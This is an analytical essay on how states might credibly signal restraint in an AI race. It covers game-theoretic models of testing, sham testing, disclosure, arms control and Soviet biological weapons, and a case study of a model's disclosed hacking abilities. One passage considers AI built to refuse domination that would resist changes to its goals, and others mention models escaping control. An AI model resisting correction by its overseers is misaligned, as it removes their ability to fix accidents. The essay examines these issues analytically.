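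In Patell and Guest's model, a signal costs restrained and unrestrained states the same. The base case used earlier is more favourable to testing, because each unit costs the unrestrained state 3 and the restrained state only 1. But with being believed now worth 10 to the restrained state and 40 to the unrestrained one, the restrained state will build no more than 10 units, while the unrestrained state gains from imitating it up to 13.3 units (40/3).

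| Size of programme | Restrained state's net gain | Unrestrained state's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5 | +25 |
| 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 13.3 | −3.3 | 0 |

Testing could distinguish a restrained state from an unrestrained one only if each unit of testing were more than four times as costly for the unrestrained state. Delay is unlikely to be that much more costly for the unrestrained state if its own armed forces can use the model in the meantime.

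### Changes in power and in leaders

The power-shift problem is that rivals must judge from a signal sent today how the sender will behave once it is much stronger. Suppose the United States pledges assets worth 3% of its annual output, which it would forfeit if it threatened China's survival. If powerful AI then made its economy ten times larger, the same assets would be worth only 0.3% of output. A loss that seems serious today might not deter the later government that would have to bear it.

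A state also faces fewer constraints as it grows more powerful. Yoder notes that in the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order. This gave American observers little reassurance, because a hostile China would also have cooperated while it was weak, to avoid provoking opposition. China was the rising state then, whereas Patell and Guest are concerned with an American rise. Each government therefore has reason to suspect that the other's present caution is temporary.

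The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change after it has sent an honest signal. New leaders may take over, and a testing programme built by one president is weak evidence of the next one's intentions. The same leaders may also become more ambitious once domination is within reach. With the numbers above, even if China were certain of current American restraint, it would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance of a change before the United States gained its advantage. If the chance of a change is 6% a year, it reaches 22% after four years.

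Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with long records of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and keeping up regular diplomacy so that assurances stay current. Neither step would bind a later administration.

History offers some evidence that power doesn't always corrupt a state's intentions. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* points out that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer the world, and credits ethical, political and normative constraints. But the United States had few bombs in those years, so its restraint is only a rough guide to what a state with a decisive advantage would do.

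### Penalties and deposits

Tied hands work differently in this model because the state incurs a penalty only if it exploits its advantage. If the penalty is at least 30, even an unrestrained government gains nothing by dominating China. Restrained and unrestrained governments both agree to the penalty in advance and then hold back. China still can't tell them apart, but it is reassured because the penalty would deter either type.

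Patell and Guest did find one case in which tying hands distinguishes a restrained government from an unrestrained one. The unrestrained government must be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight a preventive war than tie its hands. China learns from the refusal that the government is unrestrained and attacks, so the war that the signal was supposed to prevent happens anyway.

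A penalty of 30 or more would be hard to arrange. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary. They also point out that foreign governments might be unable to punish one, because a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

They also suggest giving Congress more control over decisions to use force. The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and finish within a day, so that definition might not cover it.

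Escrow would replace these political penalties with a material one. A difficulty is that if the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, an unrestrained government could wait until then and attack. To avoid this, Patell and Guest propose keeping large numbers of AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

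The deposit's size is another problem, because an unrestrained government would forfeit any deposit smaller than the 30 it expected to gain. Economic growth could also make even a huge deposit trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government willing to threaten China's survival seems unlikely to stop just to avoid losing artefacts.

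An unrestrained United States might also take its deposit back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the assets at the first sign of an attack, so the United States would have to strike the host and China at once. But a state strong enough to dominate China could probably intimidate a smaller host beforehand. Placing chips abroad is the most practical of these ideas, though it would work better if the American advantage were modest rather than decisive.

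### Technical limits that rule out an attack

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for measures that would make exploitation difficult or impossible rather than costly. For example, a state could build AI that lacked the abilities needed for domination, or that refused to help with domination even when its operator asked. The stop rule discussed earlier would partly serve this purpose if it covered models that were too good at attacking others and applied to the armed forces.

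One modest approach would be to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their systems should behave. Tests could then check whether models refuse to help violate that sovereignty. Such tests would be relevant to peaceful intent as well as accidents, but developers still can't make models refuse reliably. A government may also insist that developers remove such refusals, as the Pentagon's demands in February 2026 show.

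A complete guarantee would have to cover much more than direct attacks. An AI system that refused to attack anyone might still help to invent a weapon that worked without it, or help to build a successor without that limit. The limits would need to pass from each generation of AI to the next, which might require the systems to resist attempts to change their goals. Many researchers consider the ability to change those goals an important protection against accidents, so a guarantee against attack could make an accident more likely.

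Limits on weapons avoid some of these problems. "Active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, or a state could attack with its other weapons. They would also have to recognise attacks correctly, even though their owner would have reason to fake an enemy attack and the enemy would have reason to hide a real one.

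Geofencing, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area, is simpler because it depends only on the weapon's location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman missile that shuts down when it enters an adversary's airspace. But such a missile couldn't be used to retaliate either, so the United States would give up part of its deterrent.

Automatic degradation would instead punish the attacker, for example by cutting power to its military data centres if sensors detected that it had struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a slightly similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A state that built such a mechanism into its own defences would run a greater risk, because an enemy might trigger it with false evidence.

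Under any of these measures, a rival would also have to check that the limits were real and that no secret systems lacked them. Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today. They expect that several weaker measures together might reassure a rival even if none would alone.

### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

In the case considered so far, China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. They add that a rival may doubt that the United States is on course to gain one, or may expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case the United States needs to show restraint only until the rival catches up. Each of these doubts reduces the reassurance that the United States has to provide.

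In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon makes the case against artificial general intelligence (AGI) giving a state a decisive advantage. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Fearon argues that to overcome nuclear deterrence, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at the same time. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys.

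*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how confident the attacker would need to be. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, the value of domination multiplied by the chance of success must exceed the damage from retaliation multiplied by the chance of failure. If domination is worth 30 and retaliation would cost 1,000, the attacker must be more than 97% sure of success. The paper predicts a rush to pre-empt in an AGI race, but that prediction depends on its assumption that the loser could not retaliate at all.

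Others expect AI to overcome nuclear deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could make a disarming strike possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. It also suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon's argument is more convincing about a sudden strike, which nobody can practise, than about defences that a state with an enormous industrial lead could build and test over several years.

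A lower chance of a decisive advantage affects the result in two ways, by making China less inclined to attack and by reducing what an unrestrained United States gains from being left alone. The table below keeps the base-case costs of testing and assumes that both governments agree on the chance.

| Chance of a decisive advantage | China attacks if it thinks the chance of an unrestrained United States is above | Imitation pays up to | Programmes that separate the types |
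|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 13.3 units | None |
| 67% | 30% | 10 units | None strictly |
| 50% | 40% | 8.3 units | 8.3 to 10 units |
| 25% | 80% | 5.8 units | 5.8 to 10 units |

Below 20%, China wouldn't attack even if it were certain that the United States was unrestrained. Testing can therefore work as a signal when a decisive advantage is possible but less than two-thirds likely. This assumes that testing costs an unrestrained state three times as much as a restrained one. If it cost both the same, as in Patell and Guest's model, no testing programme would distinguish them in any row.

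The two governments may disagree about the chance of a decisive advantage. Suppose Washington puts it at 25% and Beijing at 100%. An unrestrained United States would then stop imitating at 5.8 units, so a programme of 8 units would be real evidence of restraint. But if Beijing assumed that Washington also put the chance at 100%, it would think imitation was worthwhile up to 13.3 units and would dismiss the programme. A mistaken belief in a decisive advantage can therefore undermine the signal as much as a real advantage can.

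American officials encourage that belief. The National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future of military power", as CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* notes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to move faster than adversaries such as China to put AI into everything the military does, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

Even so, a preventive war seems unlikely for now. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though the essay in *Qiushi* suggests that some in Beijing no longer dismiss it. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly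 improving itself.

### Responses short of war

Patell and Guest's game gives China only two choices, to attack or to do nothing, but real governments can also respond in limited ways. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, modelled a declining state that partly contains a rising one without going to war. Because the rising state then meets some opposition whatever it does, a hostile one gains less by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, likewise found that when limited responses are available, a rising state can credibly show its aims by holding back.

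In the example above, containment that cut the value of domination from 30 to 15 would have the same effect on imitation as the 50% row of the table. Programmes of 8.3 to 10 units would again separate the types, if containment didn't also raise the restrained state's costs. American limits on chip exports are a form of containment. By this reasoning, they could make Chinese cooperation more informative to Washington, though they also make Beijing doubt American intentions. China has fewer obvious ways to slow American AI. Cyberattacks on data centres might not work, and they could start the war that both sides want to avoid.

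China could instead make itself harder to dominate. Fearon recommends strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If China protected its submarines and isolated its nuclear command systems from outside networks, an unrestrained United States would gain less by deceiving it, so the same American testing programme would be more believable as a sign of peaceful intent. Fearon warns that such measures can create new dangers, and Washington might see new Chinese nuclear forces as a threat.

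## What a rival can infer when test details are secret

The calculations so far have assumed that a rival can see how much testing a state really does. In practice, a foreign analyst can observe a testing programme's external features much better than the work done inside it.

| What outsiders can often see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|
| Budgets, buildings and job advertisements | The content of the tests, and how hard the testers try to bring out dangerous abilities |
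| Laws, agreements and testing institutions | Raw results |
| Summaries that agencies or developers publish | Whatever the summaries leave out |
| The date on which the public gets a model | Unreleased models, and who used the released one first |
| A late release | Whether a bad result caused the delay |

Spies and satellites give a rival more to observe. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, mentions power consumption, satellite imagery, hiring, publications and the movement of supplies. An analyst might use these to work out when a laboratory trains its models, but not what its testers found. A rival would learn most from knowing whether a state ever gave up a valuable model because of a bad result, but that is among the hardest facts to observe.

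Careful states have good reasons to keep some test details secret. Developers who knew the questions in advance could train a model to pass, and a full account of a hacking test could help hackers.

### Sham testing

An unrestrained state can exploit this secrecy by running a sham programme that looks like testing from outside but costs less and doesn't constrain the state. It could hire staff and publish summaries while giving its evaluators an outdated model or ignoring their findings.

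In the base case, genuine testing costs the unrestrained state 3 a unit. Suppose that sham testing costs it one fifth as much, 0.6 a unit, and that the rival can't tell the two apart. Since trust is worth 10, the unrestrained state now gains from imitating up to 16.7 units of testing (10/0.6), but the restrained state will still build no more than 10 units.

| Apparent size of programme | Restrained state, genuine testing | Unrestrained state, genuine testing | Unrestrained state, sham testing |
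|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5 | −5 | +7 |
| 8 | +2 | −14 | +5.2 |
| 10 | 0 | −20 | +4 |

Genuine testing still costs the unrestrained state three times as much as the restrained one, but this no longer matters because the unrestrained state doesn't have to do any. A rival therefore can't tell the two types of state apart by any testing programme that a restrained state would pay for.

A chance of exposure can restore separation. If a state loses the whole value of trust when its rival discovers the sham, a sham of 5 units, which costs 3, is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 70%. For a sham of 9 units, which costs 5.4, the threshold is 46%. A rival with poor intelligence about a testing programme therefore has reason to look for a larger programme than it would need if it could see the details.

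Partial detection helps even when the risk of being caught deters no one. Suppose that 50 of 100 possible rivals are restrained and test properly, that the other 50 run sham programmes, and that an analyst catches half of the shams without mistaking any genuine programme for one. Of the 75 programmes that still look genuine, 50 are genuine, so the analyst's confidence that a rival running one of them is restrained rises from 50% to two-thirds, the point at which slowing down becomes as good as racing.

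### When the observer doesn't know the sender's costs

The separation condition assumes that a rival knows what testing costs each type. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies senders who differ both in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were watching, and in their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can do more than that to impress an observer. Frankel and Kartik's slides for *Improving Information* count willingness to cheat as part of gaming ability.

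Suppose 50 of 100 states would run 6 units of testing for their own reasons and the other 50 would run only 2. Of those other 50, 25 could each fake the missing 4 units at a total cost of 1, while the remaining 25 would each have to spend 8. A rival checks only whether a programme appears to reach 6 units.

If passing this check is worth 0.5 to a state, nobody fakes, and every state that passes is careful. If passing is worth 5, the 25 skilled fakers pass too, so only 50 of the 75 states that pass are careful. The rival also learns that every state that failed is bad at faking, but it wanted to know which states are careful. Frankel and Kartik found more generally that as the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

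Testing programmes may therefore be more reliable evidence now, when few foreign governments base decisions on them, than they would be if a major agreement depended on them. Frankel and Kartik also found that adding observers can leave existing observers less well informed. If an American testing report had to reassure Beijing as well as inform Congress, its writers would have more reason to make it look good, and Congress might learn less from it.

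One remedy is to respond less strongly to the evidence. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) shows that a decision-maker can gain by committing to rely on data less than would otherwise seem sensible, because people then have less reason to manipulate it. In the example, a rival that offered a reward worth less than 1 for passing would attract no fakers. Such a rival might slow down slightly in response to a good testing programme and wait for other evidence before doing more. This commitment is hard to keep once the programme looks convincing.

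### Evidence that a state can withhold but not forge

Some evidence is convincing because a liar could not produce it, however much they spent. Examples might be a test that the rival can repeat or a record from an instrument that both sides trust. Economists call the release of such evidence verifiable disclosure, and the sender can still choose to withhold it.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a sender with verifiable evidence can't gain by hiding it. Suppose an audit gives each state's testing programme a score of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, all equally likely. Each state can publish its score or stay silent, and it wants its rival to think the score is high.

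If every state stayed silent, the rival would assume the average score, 60. States that scored 80 or 100 would do better to publish. The average among the silent states would then be 40, so states with 60 would publish too. The average among the rest would be 30, so states with 40 would also publish. Only states with 20 would stay silent, and the rival could infer their score from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

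Buyers can apply the same reasoning to sellers. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's projected lifetime costs. A sceptical buyer would wonder which charts the salesman had left in the office.

If unravelling worked for AI, every state or company with anything better than the worst result would volunteer it, and rivals wouldn't need to demand disclosure. But very few of the Chinese models that SemiAnalysis examined had published safety results, and it would be rash to conclude that all the others were as dangerous as possible. Some of their developers may not care what foreigners think. Unravelling also has demanding conditions, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that the sender must be able to prove any true claim.

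### Why silence stays ambiguous

A state can't prove that it has no test results. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this is enough to stop unravelling, because a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none. In the audit example, suppose some states have never been audited and would have scored 60 on average, the same as the audited states.

| States with no audit | Scores that audited states hide | Average score among silent states |
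|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 34 |
| 50% | 20 and 40 | 51 |

When half the states have no audit, the rival rates both the unaudited states and those with the worst score at 51. This helps the states with the worst score, which would otherwise be rated 20, and hurts the unaudited states, which would otherwise be rated 60. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* argues more generally that unravelling can fail whenever the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. With AI, a foreign analyst often can't tell whether a developer ran a particular test, especially on a model the developer never released.

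A state might also choose not to find out what its models can do. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies senders who must spend resources to gather evidence. If the receiver can watch them gathering it, they can commit themselves to learning less, which leaves the receiver worse off. For example, a government that openly declined to test its models for hacking ability would have no bad result to hide, and rivals could infer nothing about the models from its silence. Watching a rival's testing programme more closely can therefore leave a state less informed if the rival responds by testing less.

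Revealing evidence can also harm the sender. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, a sender discloses only if the improvement in the receiver's opinion outweighs that harm. Suppose that publishing an audit does a state harm equivalent to losing 25 points. In one equilibrium, only states that score 80 or 100 publish. A state that scores 60 would be left with 35 if it published, so it stays silent and its rival assumes 40, the average of the silent states' scores.

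*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats the models of Dye and Verrecchia as two cases of one theory, in which each sender privately knows its own cost of disclosure. In Verrecchia's model the cost is the same for everyone, while in Dye's it is either zero or infinite. Most real secrets probably fall between these two cases, and a rival can only guess how valuable they are.

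A restrained state that stays silent to protect military secrets therefore looks the same to a rival as an unrestrained one. Suppose that 50 of 100 states are restrained and have good evidence of it, but 20 of those 50 cannot publish it without exposing important military secrets. The 50 unrestrained states have no good evidence to publish. If the other 30 restrained states publish, 70 states are silent and 20 of them are restrained, so silence lowers a rival's belief that a state is restrained from 50% to 29%. If 45 of the restrained states had such secrets, silence would lower it only to 47%. The more common a rival thinks good reasons for secrecy are, the less it should infer from silence.

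Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can survive moderate disclosure costs when extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because observers then take silence as a sign of something very bad. They also tested their theory on company managers' earnings forecasts and found that managers publish a good deal of bad news, which the older models with fixed disclosure costs could not explain. Similarly, if a rival feared that a silent state was hiding a model that had escaped control, the state might prefer to admit to an ordinary fault, even if that revealed some of its secrets.

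### Why arms control is rare

Evidence that a state discloses to a rival can also help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman (2019) base a theory of arms control on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why states so seldom make arms control agreements, when negotiating could save both sides the resources that an arms race wastes. A state can open its territory to show that it isn't arming. With enough monitoring, each side would catch cheating at once, so neither would need to trust the other or know its type.

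In this model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Suppose an agreement gives the first state benefits worth 10, which it loses if the other catches it cheating or if its new weapons appear. The weapons would be worth 30 to it, and each attempt to build them costs 1. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, cheating has an expected gain of 5 (0.2 × 30 − 1) before counting any lost benefits. The state is deterred if it has at least a 50% chance of losing the 10. Successful attempts provide 20 percentage points of that chance because the weapons appear, so the monitor must provide the other 30 by catching about 38% of failed attempts (0.3 ÷ 0.8).

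| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Detection needed among failed attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 71% |

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The monitored state also has a security requirement: inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement.

Suppose satellites and spies alone detect 20% of failed attempts, and inspections that detected more than 50% would reveal too much. In the first row, the states can reach a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. In the second, they can reach an open deal with limited inspections. In the third, no level of inspection meets both requirements, even though both states would prefer a perfectly monitored agreement to an arms race if monitoring revealed nothing else.

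Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit their largest warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to protect France from Germany, and the French might have stopped believing the promise if they had seen how weak Britain's forces were.

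In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that their own government could not accept such inspections in return. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 became possible after they narrowed the demand to intrusive inspections at a single production facility, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

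A rival can misread secrecy, as the United States did with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. High-level American officials nonetheless took his refusals as proof that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

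Iraq was not exactly a restrained state, since it planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. But it had no weapons to hide, and it stayed silent to protect a real secret, like the 70 silent states in the example. Coe and Vaynman also argue that inspections would have averted the war if transparency had not conflicted with security. This is harder to establish, because the United States had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam.

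### Applying the theory to AI

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor any training run above a certain size. Such runs are fairly easy to notice because they need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of power. But the same data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis and where its bottlenecks were.

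Better monitoring technology may not solve this, because the software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, and a rival can store today's records until it has better software. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears this provides less data, its rival becomes more uncertain and demands more access, and the demand makes the state more fearful. He proposes "filterability", which would let the inspected state verify what a monitor collected, kept and passed on, but he considers it unproven against a hostile government.

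Testing is harder to monitor than training. Coe and Vaynman argue that the conflict between transparency and security is worst for activities that are small, quick, similar to civilian work and close to other secrets. A test may occupy a small part of a data centre for a few days, and it uses the models that a developer most wants to protect. A state that let a rival inspect its tests would have to reveal much more than one that let a rival count the chips in its data centres, unless technical methods can prove that a test took place without exposing the model.

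### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, according to Leitenberg's (2014) testimony to a US congressional committee, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. American and foreign reporters watched the disposal, so outsiders had much more evidence than the announcement alone.

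In the Soviet Union, by contrast, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. Four months later, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. A British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions. The Soviet programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, and by 1990 its scientists had tested 13 biological agents and the means of delivering them.

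Some evidence suggests that Soviet officials thought the American renunciation was a sham. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, recounts that the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg that they all had to attend briefings at which the KGB said American weapons work was continuing.

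One Soviet theory was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, which no tour of a closed laboratory could refute. Like Dye's sender, the United States could not prove that it had nothing to reveal. Leitenberg reports that Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed American programme, but the Soviet programme continued.

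Published research may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. In 1970, an American military journal ran an article on weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably took it as a sign of American policy, because in their country such an article would almost always have meant official approval.

From 1965, the FBI and the US Army also ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception had stopped by the middle of that year, months before the Soviet expansion.

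Historians disagree about the deception's effect. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the Soviet programme calls the deception a horrendous mistake. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's summary of the book, says it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports the book's stronger claim that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. The Central Committee documents he obtained, which date from 1986 to 1992, never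 mention it.

The programme's supporters had other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for genetics, which Soviet science had neglected for decades, and saw that military projects would attract it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme, had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. A rumour of secret American work helped both men, whether or not they believed it. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had really stopped such work, but may not have told the people below them.

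The New York Review of Books gives a darker explanation: the Soviet authorities saw the convention as a chance to gain a monopoly on biological weapons, and told their scientists that it was a cover for American work on them. On this reading, the leaders believed the American signal and exploited it. Even a signal of restraint that a rival fully believes can fail if the rival does not intend to restrain itself.

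The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, since the Soviet files from the time of the decision remain closed. Disbelief seems well documented among the scientists and less so among the leaders. The signal also had a weakness unrelated to secrecy. The United States ended its programme partly because it thought biological weapons had little military use, and an unrestrained state might give up a weapon for the same reason.

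American intelligence did no better at assessing the Soviet programme. FAS quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgement that American reporting in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". The West got its first detailed account from the director of a Soviet laboratory who defected in 1989.

### Does testing for dangerous abilities look like weapons work?

Defensive and offensive biology look similar from outside. Scientists who develop a vaccine have to grow the pathogen, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows this for protective purposes. In 1933, the Soviet army set up a vaccine laboratory near Moscow, and by the end of the year it had merged the laboratory with one run by the secret police to form an institute that worked on weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such overlaps between civilian and military technology affect arms control. Daley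 uses their comparison between missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where a single fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

Testing AI for dangerous abilities has the same problem. Evaluators testing whether a model can break into a power company's network begin much as a team planning to attack the company would, and a foreign analyst who learned of the work would not know whether its purpose was evaluation or attack.

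AI is worse in one respect, because it leaves rivals less to observe than biological weapons did. To fight a major war with biological weapons, the Soviet Union needed factories that could make thousands of tons of material within a year, and it kept at least seven or eight of them ready. Outsiders had some chance of noticing these factories. A state that has tested a model's hacking ability can use the model to attack the next day, without building a new factory that outsiders might notice.

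Defensive and offensive work differ more in what follows a test than in the test itself. A defender who finds a weakness in widely used software tells the maker, who repairs it and usually announces the repair, while an attacker keeps the weakness secret. A rival could therefore count the repairs that resulted from a government's tests, and a long record of them would be better evidence of defensive aims than the size of the testing budget. But the rival could not count the weaknesses the government had found and kept secret.

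## What test results give away to a rival

A government can answer the suspicion that its testing is a sham by publishing the results. But if the tests find that a model has an ability that could be used against other countries, such as breaking into well-defended networks, publishing the results also reveals to foreign governments that someone in that country has such a model.

A finding that a model invents facts reveals relatively little, because a rival's own models probably share that weakness. Results on hacking, weapons design and escaping human control reveal more, and these are also the dangers that a foreign government most wants its rival to test for.

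### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the company repeated the experiment.

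The company described a few flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found because the software's makers had not yet fixed them. For some of these, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document, so that readers could later check that the document already existed in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify.

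Anthropic also restricted access to the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch group had 12 members, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations received access to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic later said that general release of models with these abilities would require safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built.

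Competitors learned from the announcement that the model was dangerous, and also that a thousand runs on OpenBSD had cost less than $20,000. They also learned that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A developer planning a special hacking programme could conclude that it didn't need one.

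The method was public too. Testers gave copies of the model a program to examine in isolation, asked each copy to look for a vulnerability in a different file, and had another copy check the reports. Publishing the method is useful because defenders can apply it with other models, but attackers and competitors can too.

Outsiders soon confirmed the model's abilities. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-stage simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, collected about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in turning known flaws into attacks. These checks made both the warning and the news of Anthropic's technical leap more credible.

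*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The interview appeared two weeks after the announcement, in the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). A competitor has its own reasons to belittle such a warning, but the remark shows how easily a warning can pass for an advertisement. Beijing could have read it differently, since Anthropic also wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials.

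The public record doesn't show whether the disclosure changed any rival's schedule. Ding notes that OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gave trusted defenders access to its models, but the programme had existed since February, and the expansion may have been purely defensive. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress in general. By its own account, it started a targeted effort on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

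### The choice to warn and the choice to speed up

Ding's model has two laboratories. The first tests its AI model and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. It also knows whether it is advanced, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone its rival could still match. The rival can't observe whether the first laboratory is advanced, but it knows that advanced laboratories find dangerous abilities more often.

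A laboratory with a dangerous finding either publishes a warning or stays silent. A warning proves the danger and prompts defenders to act, but it doesn't directly reveal the laboratory's progress. The rival then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates. Proof of danger discourages the rival from accelerating, because an accident would hurt it too, but the suspicion that the laboratory is advanced encourages it to accelerate.

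Suppose that 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced (*q* = 0.6). Suppose also that a rival that knows of the danger gains by accelerating only if it thinks the sender is at least 40% likely to be advanced (*u* = 0.4). That would be the threshold if catching up were worth 10 against an advanced laboratory and nothing against any other, and the expense and added risk of accelerating together came to 4.

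If the rival accelerates, an advanced sender loses 4 (*K*<sub>H</sub>) and any other sender loses 2 (*K*<sub>L</sub>), because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect. Preparing a warning has a random cost between 0 and 10 (*C*), which only the sender knows. Ding uses *b* for the sender's return from reporting, which includes the benefit of a lower accident risk and any outside reward. In the separation condition, *b* instead means the value of being believed to be restrained.

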